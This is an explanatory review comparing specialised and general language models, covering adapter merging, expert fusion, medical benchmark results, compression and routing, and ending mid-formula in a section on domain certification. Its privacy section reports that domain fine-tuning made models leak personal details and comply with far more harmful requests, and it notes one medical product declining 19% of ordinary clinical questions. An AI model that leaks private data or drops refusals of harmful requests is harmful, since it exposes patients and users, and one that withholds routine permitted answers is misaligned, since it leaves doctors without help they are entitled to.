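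Training on the combined task can help a great deal. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 2,137 successful solutions to medical programming tasks, then trained it to prefer correct code to faulty code. The model's average on the eight sets rose from 16.9% to 59.9%, far above any of the medical specialists. This fits Ferdinan and colleagues' point that models need examples of fields being used together.

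However, the improvement barely carried over to other tasks. On four other sets of medical programming tasks outside the training data, the same model scored 20.8%, compared with 20.6% before training, and a 14-billion-parameter version stayed at 27.9%. The models had learned to solve particular kinds of problem but showed almost no sign of a wider ability to combine medicine with programming. A hospital could train a model on thousands of examples about patient databases and still get poor answers when a task combined the two fields in a new way.

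### What direct tests leave open

The before-and-after evidence from *MedAgentGym* covers only one pairing of fields, so extending it to medical law or financial mathematics would be risky. Studies that train models in suitable fields often test each field separately. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026), for example, trains on 393,000 legal and 393,000 biomedical examples but uses separate legal, biomedical and general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues use questions that combine domains in MMLU-CD, but their main results compare the base model with combined adapters, not with a single specialist.

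A before-and-after test in medical law would also have to separate the difficulty of joining fields from the difficulty of handling two tasks at once. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) offers a way to measure the second. It puts several independent tasks from the same dataset into one prompt and compares a model's accuracy on each with its accuracy when the task appears alone:

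change = accuracy with k tasks in the prompt − accuracy with one

Researchers could give a medical model and its base model some prompts with two legal questions and others with one legal and one medical question. Suppose the medical model's accuracy on the legal questions fell by 4 points when the second question was also legal and by 12 when it was medical, while the base model's fell by 4 in both cases. The medical question would then have caused the extra 8-point drop, and only in the medical model. If both models lost 12 points beside a medical question, specialisation would not be the cause. Because the two questions are independent, this would test whether medical content distracts the medical model from law. Testing whether it can use both fields in a single answer would still take questions that require both, like the one about the head scan.

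## Whether separate specialists can be combined

A hospital that needs both medical and legal knowledge could keep a specialised model for each field and combine them. It could send each request to one of the two models, merge their weights into a single model, or run both at once and use a router to weight their outputs. Any of these methods can cover medical questions and legal questions separately, but it is much less certain whether they help with a question that needs both fields.

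### Choosing one specialist per request

Suppose a medical specialist answers 90% of medical questions and 60% of legal questions correctly, a legal specialist does the reverse, and their base model gets 75% in both fields. With a router that always picks the right specialist, the combined system gets 90% in both.

When a question needs both fields and its parts are independent, either specialist succeeds in 54% of cases (0.9 × 0.6), slightly below the base model's 56%. An ideal combination, with the strengths of both specialists, would reach 81%. If the weaker field decided the result, as in the weakest-link pattern, either specialist would reach 60%, the base model 75% and the ideal combination 90%. Better routing can't close the gap between a specialist and the ideal combination, because the answer still comes from one model, without the other's knowledge.

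Tests that keep subjects apart cannot detect a loss of robustness on tasks that need several domains at once. Kumaresan's fused KALAVAI system, in which a router weights and combines three specialists' predictions, had an average loss of 2.218 on code, science and fiction. Sending each domain's text to its own specialist gave the same loss to within 0.00001, so on these tests fusion added nothing beyond choosing the right specialist.

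### What happens when adapters merge

Merging leaves one model, so the training from both fields is active on every question. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, distinguish two ways to merge LoRA adapters. One adds the finished updates:

change = a₁B₁A₁ + a₂B₂A₂

where a₁ and a₂ set the strength of each adapter. The other combines the matrices before multiplying them:

change = (a₁B₁ + a₂B₂)(a₁A₁ + a₂A₂)

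With both strengths at one half, the second version contains a quarter of each adapter's own update, plus a quarter of B₁A₂ and a quarter of B₂A₁. Each of these last two products combines a matrix from one adapter with a matrix from the other, and neither product was tested when the adapters were trained.

Adding the finished updates avoids the stray products, but the updates can still conflict. If medical training raises a weight by 3 and legal training lowers it by 1, the sum raises it by 2, which may suit neither field.

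### A test with questions that join subjects

Wang and colleagues tested merged adapters on MMLU-CD, their benchmark in which each question combines exam material from two subject groups. It has 1,500 four-option questions, 500 for each pairing of the humanities, the social sciences and STEM. One question is about how a study of squirrels bears on psychological egoism, the claim that people act only from self-interest. The humanities group includes law, but the STEM group contains anatomy and biology rather than clinical medicine, so the benchmark only partly resembles the questions that arise in a hospital.

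The experiment simulates organisations that cannot share their data and have only small computers. Wang and colleagues first pruned LLaMA-3-8B from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion by removing rows and columns from its weight matrices. For each subject group, they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the pruned model, using between 2,731 and 4,178 ordinary exam questions. They then filled the missing rows and columns with zeros so that the adapters fitted the full model, which means each adapter changes only the weights that were not pruned. They merged two adapters and added the result to the full model.

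They tried three merging methods. FedAvg averages the adapters' two matrices, A and B, entry by entry. FFA-LoRA normally keeps A fixed and averages only B, and FedSA-LoRA shares A while each organisation trains its own B. The last three rows of the table add LoRA-CR, a step before merging that Wang and colleagues designed to reduce conflict between adapters.

| Model | Average (%) | Humanities and social sciences (%) | Humanities and STEM (%) | Social sciences and STEM (%) |
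|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.49 | 44.03 | 37.63 | 33.80 |
| FedAvg | 38.25 | 43.26 | 37.82 | 33.67 |
| FFA-LoRA | 38.06 | 43.60 | 37.44 | 33.14 |
| FedSA-LoRA | 36.68 | 44.14 | 34.91 | 31.00 |
| FedAvg with LoRA-CR | 39.37 | 45.83 | 39.03 | 33.24 |
| FFA-LoRA with LoRA-CR | 39.68 | 46.35 | 38.77 | 33.93 |
| FedSA-LoRA with LoRA-CR | 40.02 | 47.97 | 38.41 | 33.67 |

Wang and colleagues describe the results without LoRA-CR as a catastrophic failure, which is too strong. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 38%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the average over all 1,500 questions has one of about 1.3 points. The worst merged model averaged 1.8 points below the base model and the best 1.5 points above it, so most of the differences could be noise. Counting the answers that changed would give a more precise comparison. If only 10% of answers differed between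 two models, the standard error of the difference in their averages would be about 0.8 points.

The base model's score was also low, which left little room for merging to reduce it. Guessing would give 25%, and LLaMA-3-8B's score after correcting for lucky guesses was only about 18%. The experiment shows neither a clear gain from merging nor a collapse in accuracy.

Even if the drop is real, merging might not have caused it. Wang and colleagues did not compare the merged models with the base model plus a single adapter, or with one adapter trained on both subject groups. They trained each adapter on a model with half its weights missing, so some of what it learned may have compensated for the missing half. That compensation is unnecessary on the full model and could harm its performance.

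The adapters may also have learned too little to contribute. In Kumaresan's experiments with LoRA, the specialists were worse on average than the base model in their own domains at every rank tested. The fused model did 0.3% better than the best specialist at rank 8 and 13.9% worse at rank 64. Before attributing poor results to a merging method, researchers should check that each specialist beats the base model in its own domain.

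### Measuring conflict between adapters

Wang and colleagues blame conflict between the adapters and define a score for it. They place the two updates side by side and use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its main directions, to find directions that the adapters share. Along each direction, a vector z describes what one adapter does. The average of the adapters' vectors, with longer vectors counting for more, gives a consensus vector m. The conflict score for that direction is

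c = sum of ‖z‖ × (1 − cos(z, m)) / (2 × sum of ‖z‖)

where ‖z‖ is the length of an adapter's vector and cos(z, m) is 1 if it points the same way as the consensus and −1 if it points the opposite way. A score of 0 means complete agreement.

Suppose the medical adapter's vector has length 3 and the legal adapter's has length 1 and points the opposite way. The consensus points the same way as the medical vector, so only the legal vector conflicts with it, and the score is (1 × 2) / (2 × 4) = 0.25. Two vectors of equal length at right angles score about 0.15. Wang and colleagues give the scale as 0 to 1, but with two adapters the score cannot exceed 0.5, because the consensus always leans towards the longer vector.

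LoRA-CR multiplies each vector by (1 − c) and by its cosine with the consensus, or by zero if the cosine is negative. In the example with opposed vectors, the medical update keeps 75% of its length and the legal update is reduced to zero. When the vectors are at right angles, both keep about 60%. LoRA-CR therefore resolves a direct conflict by dropping the weaker update, which is at odds with the aim of preserving knowledge from both fields.

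LoRA-CR also shrinks the updates, which keeps the merged model closer to its base. This alone could improve a merged model that had fallen below the base model, whatever the cause. The measured conflict fell by only about 0.2%, while accuracy rose by as much as 3.8 points on one pairing. LoRA-CR also helped more when the adapters came from more heavily pruned models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to greater competition for the remaining space. The same pattern would appear if heavier pruning simply produced worse adapters. Shrinking both adapters by a fixed amount, regardless of conflict, would show how much the conflict score contributes.

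### Merging finance with mathematics

The best evidence for merging comes from Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*. They took three public models that other teams had made from Llama 3 8B by continued pretraining on finance, mathematics and Japanese. They tested these and several merged versions on 18 financial tasks, ranging from judging the mood of a headline to calculations from company accounts.

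Their simplest method, task arithmetic, adds up each specialist's changes to the base model:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

Here W₀, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the base model and the two specialists, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each specialist's change from the base model to keep. Another method, TIES, keeps only the largest changes, then drops any whose sign disagrees with the majority.

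Ueda and colleagues first merged each specialist with the base model to see whether it recovered abilities lost in training. They then merged the two best results and finally added the third specialist. The table shows the average scores with task arithmetic.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 24.88 |
| Finance | 35.89 |
| Mathematics | 23.85 |
| Japanese | 25.29 |
| Finance and base | 36.50 |
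| Mathematics and base | 27.43 |
| Japanese and base | 26.00 |
| Finance and mathematics | 38.92 |
| Finance, mathematics and Japanese | 37.82 |

Merging the mathematics model with its base produced a model that scored higher than either alone. Ueda and colleagues interpret this as recovered general knowledge, but all the tasks were financial, and they acknowledge that they did not measure general abilities. Harmon and colleagues tested models on close to 100 subject areas and found that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixing some of the base model back into a medical specialist may therefore not restore its knowledge of law.

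The second stage is more relevant to cross-domain tasks. Ueda and colleagues measure complementarity by subtracting the better of the two original models' scores from the merged model's score on each task, then averaging the differences. The merged finance and mathematics model scored 2.0 points on this measure. A perfect router that picked the better original model for each task would score zero, so merging did better on average than choosing between the models.

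The improvements were particularly large on tasks that required complex calculations from financial documents. Ueda and colleagues call an ability emergent if the merged model can solve a problem that neither original could. In one example, a company's investment result was −$46 million in 2017, and the models had to calculate the change if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The finance model misread the table and answered $5 million, while the mathematics model produced irrelevant calculations. The merged model found both figures and gave the right answer, $66 million, although it first misdescribed the 2017 figure as a change from the previous year.

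Merging could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Another question asked for the percentage growth from revenue of $1,114 million to a hypothetical $2,000 million. The mathematics model correctly answered 79.5%, but the merged model rescaled the earlier figure for no reason and answered 0.81%. Two examples can't show which outcome is more common, but the average scores suggest that merging helped more often than it hurt on these tasks.

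Ueda and colleagues chose the best of nine settings at each stage by its score on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the gains somewhat. The losses in the third stage are stronger evidence because they occurred despite this selection. Adding the Japanese model lowered the average by 1.1 points with task arithmetic and by 6.8 points with TIES. The similarity between two models' weights predicted how far a merged model would beat their average, but not whether it would beat the better of the two. A hospital that wants to merge specialists in medicine, law and finance would therefore have to merge them and test the result.

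### Word problems that need code

Prabhakar and colleagues also tested a task that needs two skills at once. They trained one adapter for Llama 7B on mathematics problems and another on programming instructions. The test consisted of 1,319 school word problems with large numbers, such as one about five pies cut into 425,558 pieces each. Language models often get such arithmetic wrong, so the model had to work out how to solve each problem and write the solution as a Python program for a computer to run.

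Prabhakar and colleagues' method, CAT, adds the finished updates from two adapters and learns a separate strength for each adapter in each layer of the model. It learns these strengths in one pass through a small sample of the two original training sets, while the adapters stay fixed. CAT beat other merging methods by an average of 43% and beat training one adapter on both datasets by 12%. Three of the other merging methods had some advantages, because Prabhakar and colleagues reported the best settings for two of them and gave the third at least five examples of the combined task.

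Unlike in the financial case, neither adapter's training data was meant to teach the combined task, which suggests that a model can sometimes combine two skills without the examples of combined use that Ferdinan and colleagues consider necessary. But the mathematics data came from an expanded version of the problem set on which the test was based, so much of the remaining task was to write a familiar kind of solution as code. Combining medicine and law is different, because a fact from one field can change which rule applies in the other.

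Another task Prabhakar and colleagues tested is closer to professional work. It combines an adapter trained on biology textbooks with one trained to answer questions about a passage, then tests the combination on questions about biomedical texts. The texts still supply most of the facts, however. The researchers tested only pairs of skills and left larger combinations for later work.

Several differences could explain the contrast with MMLU-CD. CAT adds the finished updates and learns how much of each to use, and pruning never separated its adapters from the full model. The tasks also differ, since MMLU-CD mostly tests whether a model knows enough about two subjects, and a few thousand exam questions may not supply much of that knowledge.

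### Running specialists side by side

KALAVAI avoids conflicts between weights by keeping every specialist intact. Kumaresan gives a formula for when this is worthwhile:

gain ≈ 0.82 × D − 2.72

D is the average percentage by which the specialists reduce the loss in their own domains. The gain is the percentage by which the fused system's average loss is lower than the best single specialist's. The formula predicts no gain when D is below about 3.3%, because specialists that have learned so little add almost nothing to the fused system.

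The formula is based on only six experiments, and its slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.28. It predicts a 10.1% gain for the three specialists in code, science and fiction, but they gained 7.7%. A later experiment with 20 specialists had almost the same D (15.7%) but a gain of 16.7%.

The number of domains probably explains much of this difference. If each of n specialists reduces the loss in its own domain by D and leaves the others unchanged, the best single specialist lowers the average by only D/n, while the fused system lowers it by D. The gain is then roughly

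D × (1 − 1/n)

For a D of 15.7%, this gives about 10% with three domains and 15% with 20. Much of the gain therefore comes from comparing a system that covers every domain with a model that covers one. The gain does not measure whether the specialists can solve a problem together.

The system does restore breadth well, though. Fusing specialists in medicine, European law and patents lowered the average loss from the base model's 2.95 to 2.42. The best specialist reached 2.69, and averaging the specialists' weights gave 2.71. The advantage may shrink with better base models. When Kumaresan started from a fully trained Pythia model with one billion parameters, the gain from fusing code, science and fiction specialists fell to 0.4%, although it was still 5.2% for a model with 6.9 billion.

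The fused system's better predictions also did not clearly improve its answers. On five ordinary benchmarks, the system with one-billion-parameter specialists averaged 49.6%, against 50.6% for the base model. With 6.9-billion-parameter specialists, it averaged 52.2% against 51.6%. Kumaresan treats differences of this size as noise.

In principle, running specialists together could still help with a cross-domain question, because the router can switch between them mid-answer. For example, the medical specialist might write that a head scan shows the patient's face. The legal specialist would then have that sentence in its input and could apply the rule on identifiable data. A system that picks one specialist for the whole request can't combine their knowledge in this way.

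In five prompts that mixed domains, Kumaresan found that the router switched between specialists 11 times, though not all of the switches made sense. In a request to derive an equation for protein folding with pandas, a Python tool, the router sent "protein" to the science specialist and "pandas" to the code specialist, but "folding" went to fiction. In a request for Python code to simulate *Romeo and Juliet*, it sent "Python" to fiction and "plot" to code. Kumaresan recorded only which specialist the router chose, so the experiment does not show whether switching led to correct answers.

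### Building the experts into one model

*Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* puts the specialists in one mixture-of-experts model. In each layer it converts, the method keeps the original feed-forward block as a general expert and adds two copies, one for biomedicine and one for law. All three start out identical, so the new model initially gives the same answers as the original. A router picks two experts for each token.

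The router first learns from only 256 examples each of general, biomedical and legal text. Training rewards it for choosing the general expert on general text, and penalises it for choosing the legal expert on biomedical text or the biomedical expert on legal text. The method then trains the biomedical and legal experts on data from their own fields, while the router continues to learn and everything else stays fixed.

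The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on separate biomedical, legal and general tests.

| Model | Biomedical (%) | Legal (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.2 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 50.7 | 53.9 | 51.6 |
| Two LoRA adapters with equal weight | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| Upcycled experts | 68.4 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

The upcycled model improved in both fields without losing general ability. Results with Qwen3 8B were similar. Biomedical accuracy fell to 62.3% when both experts were trained on all the specialised data instead of only their own field. Removing the router's special training had a smaller effect, with scores of 67.2% in biomedicine and 66.6% in law.

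Accuracy on legal tests improved unevenly. It rose from 52.3% to 75.5% on a test of identifying the correct statement of a court's holding, but only from 68.0% to 68.8% on the legal parts of MMLU. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect practice with particular legal tasks rather than broader knowledge of law.

None of the tests combines medicine and law, and the router's training could make such questions harder for the model. A question about sharing a head scan might need both the biomedical and legal experts, but the initial training penalises the router for using the legal expert on biomedical text or the reverse. Different tokens can still go to different experts, so other parts of the model may still combine the two fields. A few cross-domain examples that reward using both experts would be a natural addition to the training.

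### Training on all the domains together

Developers who can pool their data can more simply train one model on all of it. Kumaresan gave a single model the same total amount of training as the three specialists in code, science and fiction. Its average loss was 2.229, almost the same as the fused system's 2.218, though it was better at fiction and worse at code and science. A larger single model, with 1.4 billion parameters (slightly more than the three specialists combined), did better than both, with a loss of 2.143. KALAVAI's main advantage is therefore that contributors can keep their data private, which matters when, for example, a hospital and a law firm aren't allowed to exchange records.

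*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes the same comparison for reinforcement learning, starting with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after supervised fine-tuning. One version learned mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use together. The other was made by training a specialist in each domain and then combining the five by distillation, in which a new model wrote answers and the specialist for each domain guided its choice of words.

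Mixed training averaged 61.2 across nine benchmarks and the combined specialists averaged 61.6, but mixed training needed only 58.3% as much computing time. When both had a similar amount of computing time, mixed training scored 4.15 points higher. Merging the specialists' weights directly could also come close, at 61.0 with TIES, but simply averaging the weights reached only 53.7.

Merging some pairs of specialists improved performance in one domain but reduced it in the other. Merging the programming specialist into the mathematics specialist raised the score on a mathematics competition from 77.7 to 80.3, but the merged model scored 60.4 on a programming benchmark, below the programming specialist's 65.0. Training on mathematics or programming improved tool use only in models that had also been trained on tool use. Merging either specialist with the tool-use specialist raised the tool-use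 score by two to three points.

Mixed training also made the model worse at judging its own work. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well each model could judge whether its own solutions were correct after reading the full reasoning. The model scored 83.3 before reinforcement learning and 82.3 after the specialists' weights were merged, but only 58.1 after mixed training. The largest drop was on instruction-following tasks, where the score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. A model with mixed training can therefore match a combination of specialists on final answers and still be much worse at detecting its own mistakes. This weakness would matter when an error in the medical part of an answer carries over undetected into the legal part.

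## What specialised models gain in accuracy, cost and access

A hospital might accept a medical model that is worse at law if the model is much better at medicine, or if it runs on a machine without enough memory for a good general model. Medicine has the most direct comparisons between specialised and general models, and in many of them the medical model is no more accurate than the general model it was built from. Specialising is more useful for tasks that general models do badly and on small devices.

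### Medical models against their base models

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their base models on three sets of questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in each prompt. The medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%, and the rest were ties. There were only 30 comparisons, and two of the three sets cover only the meanings of abbreviations in the notes. On medical knowledge questions, the medical models won 12.4% of 89 comparisons and lost 38.2%.

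Some of these losses came from the answer format. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to pick an option letter, the share of losses fell to 43.3% on clinical notes and 14.6% on knowledge questions. The share of wins rose to 33.3% on clinical notes but stayed at about 11% on knowledge questions. Medical training may therefore do less harm than the main results suggest, but it still brings little benefit.

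Earlier studies claimed larger gains partly because their comparisons were weaker. The developers of three of the seven families of medical models had not compared them with their base models, and none had tested whether the differences could be due to chance. To measure the effect of weaker comparisons, Jeong and colleagues chose prompts that suited only the medical models and counted every difference in accuracy, however small, as a win or a loss. On knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

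Not allowing ties explains part of that jump, since more than half of the fair comparisons had been ties. But unequal prompts alone can reverse a result. With three worked examples in each prompt, Clinical Camel, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, won none of its comparisons on knowledge questions when each model used its own best prompt. It won 54.5% when both used the prompt that suited Clinical Camel, even with the test for chance still applied. On one set of questions, the two models' best prompts had different worked examples but otherwise differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

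Medical training helped a little when developers also fine-tuned both models on the type of question in the test. The medical models won 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

### Exam scores and clinical work

Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* that 11 of 12 medical models got worse on at least one clinical task. The tasks included summarising patients' questions and finding facts in long records. Four models got worse on all six tasks, and one, a version of BioMistral made by merging weights, got better on all six.

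The table shows how some of the models differed from their general counterparts, in points. The exam results come from earlier evaluations.

| Model | Medical exams | Short clinical tasks | Long clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B (merged) | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Med42 8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Aloe 8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42 70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |

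The medical model has the better exam score in every row, so a hospital that looked only at those scores would choose it. But all seven models built from Llama 3 or 3.1 did worse on the long tasks. One of these tasks tests whether a model can recognise that a patient's record does not contain the answer, and their scores on it fell by 13 to 79 points. Some models also invented diagnostic codes by counting up from one number to the next.

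Some of the measured losses may be overstated because of the baseline. Dada and colleagues compare OpenBioLLM 8B with the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, but Jeong and colleagues list the untuned version as OpenBioLLM's base. If so, some of the gap could come from Meta's tuning rather than from any harm caused by medical training.

Other tests also show little consistent advantage. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests how well models critically appraise biomedical articles, and most of the differences between medical and general models are small enough to be due to chance. *MMBU* (2026) compares six pairs of models that handle images as well as text. MedGemma beat its general counterpart in several biomedical fields, while Lingshu 32B did worse than its counterpart in most of them.

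### Where specialising pays

The results are better when the base model has more to learn. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three general models on about 5.1 billion words of German medical text. They then merged each model with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table gives average scores on four German medical tests.

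| Model | Before (%) | After medical training (%) | After merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gains of six to seven points for the smaller models are probably real, while the three-point gain for the largest is less certain. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, preferred the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B to the original in 66% of comparisons. Medical training also raised the small model's share of wins against the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model from 9% to 31%. But the medical version of the largest model lost to its base model, despite scoring higher on exams.

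Medical training also had side effects. The medical version of Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original, although it had gained the most on the exams. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this fault because the answer is a single letter. The smaller models' answers also became longer. Doll and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to classify the errors, found fewer invented facts and less overconfidence in both small models, but Dada and colleagues found more invented facts in most of theirs.

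The gains can be much larger for work that follows one company's conventions. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on four tasks based on real business calls. Their 0.6-billion-parameter specialists, one for each task, averaged 59.3, while the general 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 53.1. The comparison favours the specialists somewhat, because the general model had no worked examples in its prompt. Part of each score also measures only how closely the wording matches a reference answer. However, fine-tuning also raised the average rating that another language model gave Qwen3-8B's written answers, from 3.51 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. A general model is unlikely to have learned from public text how this company labels the outcome of a call.

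### A disputed test of medical products

In a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three leading general models. They used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 tasks from HealthBench (which grades answers by criteria that physicians set), and 100 questions that doctors had asked a chatbot at work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each answer. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the technology site heise online.

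| System | Exam questions (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, though Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on the exam was three questions out of 500. Refusals may explain some of the gap on the doctors' questions. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of these questions, compared with 1 to 3% for the general models. Dennstädt does not say how the physicians marked a refusal. If every refusal got the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. The physicians found no significant difference in safety between the systems.

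Both companies objected to the study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing an undisclosed conflict of interest and the risk that the general models had seen the public test questions in training. The company says it had refused the researchers access to its system for their own product. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate criticised the small sample of doctors' questions. The team published only some of these questions, so others cannot fully reproduce the sample.

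The doctors' questions avoid most of the problem with public tests, but they have another bias. Doctors had originally put them to a GPT model, so they may be the kind of question for which doctors already prefer a general chatbot. A later preprint instead ranked OpenEvidence first, but OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

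These results do not isolate the effect of specialisation, because the companies do not disclose how their products work. A medical product may contain a fine-tuned model, or it may be a general model that searches medical literature, in which case its weights are unchanged. The study helps a hospital choose between these products, but it does not show whether medical training improved or worsened either one.

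### Speed and memory

*TrimLLM* gives the clearest figures for speed. Hu and colleagues report that dropping layers makes a model 2.1 to 5.7 times faster on consumer graphics cards than other compression methods do. The table shows how many tokens LLaMA-7B produces per second in each form.

| Version | RTX 3090 | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits | 13.4 | 16.6 | 42.3 |
| 4 bits (GPTQ) | 6.9 | 6.1 | 46.5 |
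| 4 bits (AWQ) | 7.9 | 11.0 | 115.3 |
| TrimLLM | 26.8 | 34.9 | 103.1 |

The figure of 5.7 compares TrimLLM with GPTQ, a quantisation method, on the V100, an older data-centre card. TrimLLM is about twice as fast as the uncompressed model on both the V100 and the RTX 3090, a consumer card. On the RTX 3090, a 300-token answer would take about 11 seconds instead of 22. On the A100, another data-centre card, the 4-bit AWQ version is faster than TrimLLM. Hu and colleagues explain that quantised models need suitable hardware and software to run quickly, so the advantage of dropping layers depends on the hardware and software a clinic has.

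The fast version of TrimLLM also loses some accuracy. The medical model scored 47.5% on medical exam questions when cut to about 40% of the original memory. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B that kept all its layers and was quantised to 4 bits with AWQ scored 50.7% and takes about 25% of the memory. A clinic short of memory would do better with the quantised model, unless speed matters more and TrimLLM runs faster on its GPU. Hu and colleagues report that combining the two methods can cut memory by a factor of eight.

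The memory that a model's weights need is easy to estimate:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

The table applies this to two of the models that Doll and colleagues used, and to a version of the smaller one cut to 40% of its size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, general or medical | 7.62 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
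| Qwen2.5 7B, cut to 40% | 3.05 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 23.6 | 47.2 | 23.6 | 11.8 |

A clinic with a 16-gigabyte graphics card could just fit the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B at 16 bits, with almost no memory left for the text being processed. The general Mistral Small fits more easily at 4 bits, and before quantisation it scored 71.9% on the German medical tests, against 65.3% for the medical model. Llama 3.1 8B lost about two points on exam questions when quantised from 16 bits to 4, so Mistral Small would probably still score higher in medicine. It also has had no specialised medical training that could weaken its knowledge of law.

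A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, shared with the operating system and other apps, can run Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits but not Mistral Small. The alternative to the medical model is then the general version of the same size, which scored 59.1%. Specialising adds six points in medicine, and a doctor without an internet connection may have no better option.

### Privacy and weaker refusals

Doll and colleagues argue that strict data-protection rules force hospitals to run models on their own machines, which favours small models. This is a good reason to run a model locally, but not to choose a specialised one, since a general model on the same machine would also keep patient data within the hospital.

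Fine-tuning on private records can create a privacy risk. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned chat models with up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real exchanges between a booking service and its customers. Models trained on versions of the data that still contained personal details sometimes repeated those details in answers to unrelated philosophical questions. A hospital that trained a model on its own correspondence could similarly expose personal details to any member of staff who used the model.

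The models also became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% before fine-tuning to less than 10% afterwards, even though the training data was only about bookings. The damage was worst when the data contained personal details, but removing them did not prevent it. Choudhari and Singh therefore recommend removing personal details thoroughly, as a safety measure as well as a legal duty.

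In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), by contrast, models fine-tuned on customer-support data or empathetic conversations scored 19 to 20% lower on a test of whether they respect the privacy norms of a situation. Their scores on a test of harmful tasks for AI agents changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved. The two results need not conflict, because the safety tests and training data were different. Together they mean that a hospital cannot infer from good scores in medicine and general knowledge that its model still refuses harmful requests and protects private information.

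### Requests that reach the wrong specialist

A system of specialised models depends on routing each request to the right one. Laskar and colleagues found that a specialist often fails on another specialist's task, and they advise companies to deploy specialists only if routing is reliable. They did not measure how often routers make mistakes, but their scores show that a system can tolerate only a few.

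Let a be the right specialist's score on a task, b the wrong specialist's score on it, and g the score of a single model that needs no router. The specialists are better on average only if the share of requests that go astray is below

(a − g) / (a − b)

On summaries, the summary specialist made from Qwen3-8B scored 53.0, the chatbot specialist 14.4 and one model trained on all four tasks 52.6. If the router sends more than about 1% of summary requests (0.4/38.6) to the chatbot specialist, the company would do better with the single model. The untrained base model scored 38.2, so the specialists would still beat it with up to 38% of requests misrouted. Laskar and colleagues therefore suggest using one model trained on all the tasks by default, and specialists only where they are clearly better.

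A cheap safeguard is to merge each specialist with its base model:

merged weights = α × specialist + (1 − α) × base

With α at 0.2, a merged version of Qwen3.5-9B classified 77.8% of call outcomes correctly, compared with 49.8% for the base model and 84.4% for the full specialist. On lists of follow-up actions, the merged model scored 46.7, close to the base model's 49.2, while the full specialist scored 3.6. The method works better on larger models. On the same business calls, merging the Qwen3-0.6B specialists with their base in equal parts lowered their scores by an average of 9.6 points on the task each was trained for and raised them by only 2.0 on the other tasks.

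These tasks differ more in format than in the knowledge they require, so the gains do not show that merging would restore a medical model's knowledge of law.

### Certifying that a model stays in its domain

A developer can also try to stop a specialist from answering outside its field. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this with a filter called VALID. A capable model writes an answer y to a prompt x, with probability L(y|x). A much smaller guide model, trained only on text from the domain, then estimates how probable the answer is without seeing the prompt, G(y). VALID accepts an answer of N tokens only if

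log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N

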